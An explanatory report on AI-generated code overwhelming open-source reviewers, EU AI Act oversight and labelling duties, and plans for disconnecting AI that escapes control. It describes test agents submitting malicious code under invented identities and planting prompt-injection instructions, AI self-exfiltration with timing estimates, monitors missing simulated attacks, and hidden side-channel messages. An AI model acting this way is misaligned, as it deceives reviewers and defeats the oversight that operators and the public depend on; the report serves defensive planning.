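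Some reviewers respond by reviewing less code. In November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes, a long-time reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code, announced that he would generally stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* reports that he blamed the volume of AI-generated patches. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying they make up "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". The patches he no longer reviews go to other maintainers, whose queues grow.

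Torvalds is more optimistic. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports his view, also from November, that the worst may be over. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in one part of the kernel. A working fix saves a maintainer more time than a bug report does, but somebody still has to review it.

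### Four ways to relieve or strengthen the gate

Maintainers receive too many submissions, and a few are deceptive. The common remedies help more with one of these problems than the other.

| Remedy | Too many submissions | Deceptive submissions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on open requests per newcomer | Helps directly | Little help | Delays good fixes |
| Verified identity | Helps enforce limits | Makes false identities harder | Excludes some anonymous contributors |
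| Automated checks first | Filters out obvious faults | Catches some attacks | Computing, false alarms and misplaced trust |
| Second human reviewer | Makes the queue longer | Helps if the reviewers are independent | Doubles the reading |

A limit on how many requests a newcomer may have open is simple to enforce because it applies whether or not AI wrote the code. A ban on AI contributions is much harder to enforce, for the same reason that the kernel's disclosure tag failed. Even so, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions. A limit on open requests fails if one person or agent can open many accounts. It also doesn't stop a single malicious request, which is all that the agent in AISI's test needed.

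Requiring contributors to verify their identity would make limits harder to evade and would have hindered that agent's use of invented people. It would also give maintainers someone to contact. Shambaugh found that in practice nobody could trace whose computer an agent like MJ Rathbun was running on. But projects would have to collect and protect personal data, and some good contributors have reasons to stay anonymous. Identity checks also do little about honest contributors who submit more code than reviewers can handle. The company that He and colleagues studied knew who all its developers were, and its reviewers still could not keep up.

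Automated checks can remove poor submissions before a person spends time on them. The Linux kernel project has introduced a review bot called Sashiko. According to Posch, the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski has also secured a budget to review patches with Meta's AI models, and runs several leading models on each patch to weed out invented findings. The kernel project also requires an assistant to try to reproduce a bug before reporting it, since a working demonstration is quicker to verify than an argument.

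Automated checks could gradually replace human approval. A model that reads strangers' code is also exposed to prompt injection, and AISI's agents did try to plant instructions for other AI systems. It is therefore safer to let automated checks reject or comment on a submission, but not merge it.

A second reviewer offers the best protection against someone who deceives or wears down the first. The member of the public who examined the malicious code in the AISI case was in effect a second reviewer. But a second approval helps only if the project knows it comes from a different, real person. Requiring two reviewers also adds a lot of work. At the company in He and colleagues' study, having two people review every pull request would have taken about three times as many human reviews as the company was doing at the end of the study, assuming one reviewer for each request that got any human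 review. A project short of reviewers could require two approvals only where a mistake would do the most damage, such as in code that handles passwords or builds the released version.

He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. They also advise setting targets for how many requests people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. The company had measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, which rose while human review declined.

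## European law on human oversight and reviewed publication

Open-source projects and software companies mostly decide for themselves how much human review AI output gets, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, partly limits that choice. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design those systems so that people can oversee them. Article 50 requires publishers to label some AI-generated text, but they can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for publishing it. The labelling rule has applied since August 2026, while Article 14 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

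### Oversight without approval of each action

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or biometric identification, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands, so Article 14 would probably not cover Claude Code in ordinary use.

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web version of the article as amended in July 2026, the provider must enable human overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button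 or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve a system's outputs before they take effect. Article 14 alone would allow a recruitment system to reject applicants without anyone approving the decisions, as long as an overseer can monitor the system, reverse its decisions and stop it. The overseer may step in too late, as can happen with experienced users of Claude Code. But oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator might expect prior approval for a sufficiently dangerous use.

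The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since in the experiment by Li and colleagues, security warnings often increased people's trust in a compromised agent.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act does require human approval for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully used such a system and it matched a visitor to someone on a list of banned fans, staff could not turn her away on that basis until two people had each checked the match.

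However, the two checks may not be fully independent. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. If the operator who received the alert counts as one reviewer, only one other person has to look at the match afresh.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception can remove the second check in settings where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

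The European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers' duties, requires police to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority when they use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect. They must get it either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Someone outside the investigation therefore makes the decision, but it may come two days after the search began.

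### Labels on text that nobody has reviewed

Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly enough to include politics, health, consumer safety and company reports for investors. The article applies to a storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media page, but not to a fantasy novel, an internal memo or a chatbot's answer to one user.

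At the weather firm, the rule would therefore cover a storm warning from the publishing agent, but not the program that the maintainer reviews before release. The rule also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist whose agent writes a blog may not have to label the posts.

A publisher can omit the label only if it meets two conditions. The first is human review or editorial control. The Commission takes human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval is not enough.

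The second condition is that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The public should be able to find their identity and contact details easily. The publishing company can take this role, whereas the Linux kernel's rules make the individual who submits a patch responsible for it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

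### A newsroom and an automated news site

Suppose a regional newspaper uses AI to summarise a reporter's article about a town council's decision to close a library. An editor compares the summary with the article, corrects the closing date and approves it. The publishing company holds editorial responsibility, so the summary needs no label.

If another AI tool then rewrites the approved summary and changes its substance, the exemption no longer applies, and the newspaper has to add a label or, presumably, have the editor review the new version. The Australian requirement to sign data leaving a secret network has the same purpose.

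The newspaper might illustrate the story with an AI-generated picture of the mayor locking the library's doors. If readers could mistake it for a real photograph, it is a deepfake under the Act. It then needs a label even if the editor approved it, because the exemption for human review covers only text.

Suppose an automated site turns the minutes of many town councils into 300 articles a day and publishes them unread. Each article needs a label, even if a second AI system edits it and a person corrects the grammar. The same rule applies if the site is run from outside the EU but its operator foresees readers in the EU.

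| What happens before publication | Label required? |
|---|---|
| An editor checks the facts of an AI summary and approves it | No |
| An AI tool changes the substance of the approved summary | Yes |
| An editor approves a realistic AI picture of a real person | Yes |
| A second AI edits an article and a person corrects the grammar | Yes |
| Nobody reviews the article | Yes |

Checking the facts of 300 articles a day at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, or 17 reviewers if each can read carefully for six hours. Adding a label takes almost no work, so the automated site will probably choose the label, while a newspaper with a dozen AI summaries a day can review them all in four hours.

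Article 50 rewards human review but does not require it. A false article accurately labelled as AI-generated complies with Article 50(4), although other laws, such as defamation law, still apply. The meteorological institute can therefore publish a labelled storm warning immediately, without waiting for approval.

The more readers avoid labelled articles, the more publishers gain by reviewing articles, or by claiming reviews that never took place. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, puts the maximum fine for publishers that break the labelling rules at 3% of turnover.

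### What counts as evidence of review

A voluntary code of practice describes how publishers can show that they qualify for the exemption. The final version came out on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts drafted it, and both the Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives from EU countries, have judged it adequate. By 18 November, 219 organisations, including the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min, had signed the section for deployers, according to a European Commission list (2026).

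Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. The policy must also outline the organisational measures and staff they devote to review, but it does not have to document the review of each text.

An inspector could therefore confirm that a site has reviewers and a procedure, yet find no record that anyone read a particular article. The inspector could still use staffing levels to judge roughly whether the reviewers had time to do the work. If the site with 300 articles a day dropped its labels and listed two reviewers, each working six hours a day, they would have 2.4 minutes per article, which is hardly enough to check its facts.

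Signing the code does not establish that a publisher has complied, although the Commission promotes the code as a way to gain legal certainty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

### No duty to partition

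The Act does not require companies to partition networks of AI agents or to control where the agents can send data. Its "regulatory sandboxes" are programmes in which a company tests a system under a plan agreed with a regulator, not restricted computing environments. The provider of a high-risk system might choose to use isolation to meet the Act's general cybersecurity requirements.

This limits what Article 14 could do about messages that spread between agents. An overseer can halt one system with a stop button, but that will not recall harmful instructions the system has already sent to another company's agents.

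### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. According to its preamble, this was because delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. Lawmakers fast-tracked the change so that it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It entered into force on 27 July.

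| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on deepfakes and unreviewed text | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight of listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The labelling duty for publishers was not postponed. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that the Commission released its final guidelines less than a fortnight before the duty took effect. Providers of existing AI generators got four more months to add marks that software can detect. The exemption for human review does not cover this marking duty, so the newspaper's AI provider must still mark its output even if the newspaper need not label the summary.

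A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This could give a provider a reason to release a system before December 2027 and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make the system easier to oversee.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

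Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them. As a result, he argued, these policies can do harm by giving governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and helping agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the results.

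In a hypothetical benefits office, software flags likely fraud and an official has to confirm or reject 120 flags in six hours. She has three minutes for each, too little to read most of the files. Her review makes the system look safer, but if a family wrongly loses its income, the supplier can point out that a person made the decision, and the office can blame her for not checking properly.

Green's concern about workload also applies outside government. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he gives the example of people who have to review many decisions to ban Gmail accounts on a tight schedule. The concern about blame also has some support among practitioners. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that how closely someone followed the instructions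 will matter if a system causes harm.

One reply is that the Act requires more than having a person present. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which could help show whether the software or the reviewer was at fault.

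Under Article 14, human oversight is also meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell a faulty system on the grounds that someone will check its output.

This reply addresses Green's criticism about untrained or powerless reviewers better than the criticism about overworked ones. A benefits office that did not let its official reject a flag would break the law. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, though the Act does not define it that way. Neither article requires deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

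The Digital Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but it won't apply until December 2027, so no one knows yet whether it produces better reviewers.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using it and show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, and the agency would need new evidence whenever the software or the workload changed. But it would require the benefits office to test whether an official with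 three minutes per case can catch wrong flags, perhaps by planting some deliberately.

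## Disconnecting AI systems in an emergency

The stop button that the EU's AI Act requires is useful only while someone still controls the system. Emergency plans cover what to do once that control is lost, for example because an AI has copied itself to computers its developer does not own. Partitions have failed by then, so responders have to cut off something the AI needs to run.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a framework for such responses. It uses the International AI Safety Report 2026's definition of loss of control, in which nobody controls an AI system and regaining control would be impossible or enormously expensive. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were much milder, because both companies could still stop their models once they noticed what was happening.

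### Containment before removal

The framework's first step, containment, stops the damage from growing. Responders shut down or cut off data centres, computer networks, autonomous robots, factories or electrical power. Gruetzemacher lists these roughly in order of how much harm a shutdown would do to people. Controls on training new models would not help much at this stage. Once dangerous systems exist, the priority is to control where they run, as Barnett (2025) points out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

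Second, responders have to remove the threat before they relax the containment. A hostile AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, and these might restart when services return. The surest remedy is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected hardware. Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the incident had been close to an existential disaster.

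### Automatic breakers and authorised escalation

Disconnecting AI systems usually ends an accident, such as trading agents reacting to one another in a loop. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which engineers prepare in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them, and DeepMind's proposed agent markets would too.

Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures against a hostile AI, which would adapt to the response. Officials would authorise each measure and keep it in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift. Companies and regulators could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but escalation requires authority at the level of national security.

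| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human gates | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI |
| Class 1: wider limits on infrastructure | Regulators order shutdowns and divide national networks | Authorities cut off computing clusters and networks |
| Class 2: emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Several countries shut systems down together | Authorities shut down power and production |

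The step from Class 0 to Class 1 may be abrupt. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI that has spread beyond one data centre will probably have reached many more than two or three. A developer may therefore have no option between switching off its own facility and asking a government to disrupt a whole region.

The framework requires a circuit breaker to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if someone compromises the breaker. This prevents an AI from disabling the breaker to stay online, but it also means that a fault or a deliberate attack can cause an outage. Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher generally advises against triggering them automatically.

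### Who would decide

The developer can usually handle a Class 0 incident alone. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, but the company wants shutdown for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic.

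Class 1 measures need regulators or national authorities, and Class 2 measures need the highest political approval and very strong evidence. Gruetzemacher admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly. The framework also leaves international coordination largely to future work, although no single government could reach all of an AI spread across many countries.

Until officials know the source of a cyberattack, they may not be able to tell whether they need to disconnect an AI or respond to another country. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the research organisation RAND, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and RAND gave the agents no known motive. Hugging Face also needed days to find out whose agents had attacked it.

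They may also get no warning, and a kill switch doesn't help against an attack that nobody has noticed. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every trial but missed half of the 40 every time. Anthropic has since built new monitors.

### Restoring service

Gruetzemacher suggests that after a circuit breaker trips, systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Responders could also restore infrastructure in stages. If they cut the power to stop an AI, they could disconnect the networks before switching the power back on, so that any surviving copies of it would stay isolated.

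The longer removal takes, the more harm the shutdown itself does. An outage of several days in digital infrastructure could badly disrupt supply chains. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power. This would reduce the harm and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. Large power systems should also have human-controlled physical off switches that no cyberattack can bypass.

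### Guillotine

In 2025, James Mickens and two colleagues proposed Guillotine, a system for running a dangerous model so that people could physically cut it off. *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) quotes their summary. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware. An AI might learn how to take control by studying an ordinary hypervisor or the hardware beneath it. Engineers would therefore design Guillotine's hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage, partly to prevent leaks through side channels, unintended signals such as timing.

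If this isolation failed, machinery could disconnect the network cables or flood the data centre. Cables are easy to reconnect after a false alarm, but flooding would destroy equipment that other customers may depend on.

Readers of Schneier's blog raised several objections:

- Any channel that carries useful information has some redundancy, which can conceal another message. Removing every possible leak would therefore also make the AI useless.
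- Engineers can close the kinds of weakness they know about, but not those that nobody has discovered.
- People cannot secure computers even against human hackers, so they should keep such an AI away from networks altogether.
- Operators might hand the tripwires over to the AI itself out of laziness.

The first objection restates the old dilemma of containment. It applies only while the model is connected, because a disconnected cable can't carry hidden messages. The last seems the most practical, since OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI models as monitors. Another reader was more optimistic and compared Guillotine to the blowout preventers on oil wells, which are fairly reliable. These are informal comments on a design, so they are weak evidence either way.

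Guillotine also has to be in place before the emergency, and it cannot recall copies of an AI that have already left. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, could stop some of those copies. Axios describes it as a chip that runs only with valid authorisation, so withholding authorisation would stop any AI using it. Countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips, and older chips would presumably keep working without it.

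### Shutting down the internet

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines more drastic measures, covering only those that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One is to shut down the internet so that an AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies.

| Method | What the US would need | Why it might fail |
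|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from routing traffic | Control of nearly all the main providers, most of them probably abroad | The AI might find routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the US | Stored records would keep working for a time, and an AI may not need names |
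| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private networks and satellite links would remain |

Vermeer considers the second method perhaps the most tractable, but it would take about a day for most name lookups to fail. Vermeer thinks it is impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. Slower connections would hinder an AI that has to copy a large model much more than one that only sends short instructions to copies already in place.

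Shutting down the global internet would severely disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial systems, which all depend on it. Responders would also have to search for the AI without it. Vermeer expects massive economic harm but does not estimate the amount. The cost of a past shutdown in one country would be a poor guide, because networks in the rest of the world kept working.

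The other two options also have serious problems. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but it would take about 150 of them to produce a strong pulse over a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Specialised AI tools could compete with a rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work, but they don't exist yet, and one with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control.

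Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. If governments can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres would do less collateral damage than an electromagnetic pulse. Gruetzemacher replies that even a partial network shutdown can be disruptive. The two analyses are not fully independent, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's.

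### The PHP shutdowns of October 2026

An event in October 2026 offers a small real-world comparison, although it involved isolating possible targets of an attack rather than AI systems. Researchers using AI had shown that attackers could take over servers without logging in by exploiting two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own websites, and PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October.

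The Wikimedia Foundation took several systems offline until it could repair them safely, and some users lost access to parts of Wikipedia that day (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The UK ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). The Dutch government suspended DigiD, the login residents use for public services. Britain's cyber security agency advised taking a system offline only if its owner could neither update it nor apply a temporary fix quickly enough (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns*).

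By the next day, attackers had made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) later asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The outcome alone can't answer that, because the shutdowns were not the only protection. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the fact that the biggest web hosts received fixes early, and notes that the flaws were hard to exploit.

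Some owners may still have acted too late. Amazon detected an attempted attack on one of its decoy systems on 17 October, four days before the public fixes, although it was unclear whether the attack would have worked on a real system.

These shutdowns were much easier than disconnecting a rogue AI would be. Most owners could decide for themselves to disconnect, and they knew what would make it safe to reconnect. MoveTheNeedle.news, for example, took its own website offline and restored it after installing the update, but no such update exists for an AI running on other people's computers.

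### Early or late disconnection

Whether to disconnect depends on the probability *p* that the emergency is real, the chance *s* that disconnecting will work, the damage *L* it would then prevent, and the damage *D* it causes. Disconnecting is worth it on average if *psL* is greater than *D*, that is, if *p* is greater than *D*/(*sL*).

Suppose a laboratory loses $2 million by disconnecting a computing cluster for a day, and an escape would cost $1 billion. If disconnecting works 80% of the time, it is worth doing when the chance of a real emergency exceeds 0.25%, or one in 400. Now suppose that shutting down the internet costs $1 trillion, could prevent $10 trillion of damage and has a 25% chance of working. A government would need to be more than 40% sure of a real emergency. These figures are invented, but they show why a laboratory should tolerate far more false alarms than a government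 could. But staff who had seen hundreds of false alarms might start to ignore alarms.

Waiting to disconnect an AI system usually provides better evidence but lowers the chance of success. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable AI has escaped control but still depends on computers that responders can identify. If its weights take up one terabyte, copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. A team that used its full 30 minutes to check an alert would be too late. If egress controls limited the connection to 100 megabits per second, copying would take about 22 hours. For a system that mostly sends text, that limit would interfere little with its work and give people time to investigate.

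Gruetzemacher proposes using severe measures once the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage those measures would cause. This makes sense for an accident whose harm is growing visibly, but an AI that is copying itself may have done almost no harm by the time the last good chance to stop it passes. A rule that used expected damage would allow earlier action, although leaders would then have to disrupt essential services based on a forecast.

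Responders can avoid part of this dilemma by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. They could pause the agents and cut the cluster's outside connections while leaving the computers on, so that investigators can examine the records. If the alarm is false, users lose service for a few hours. If copies are already running elsewhere, cutting off the cluster still stops more copies from leaving, but responders have to find the others on computers they don't control.
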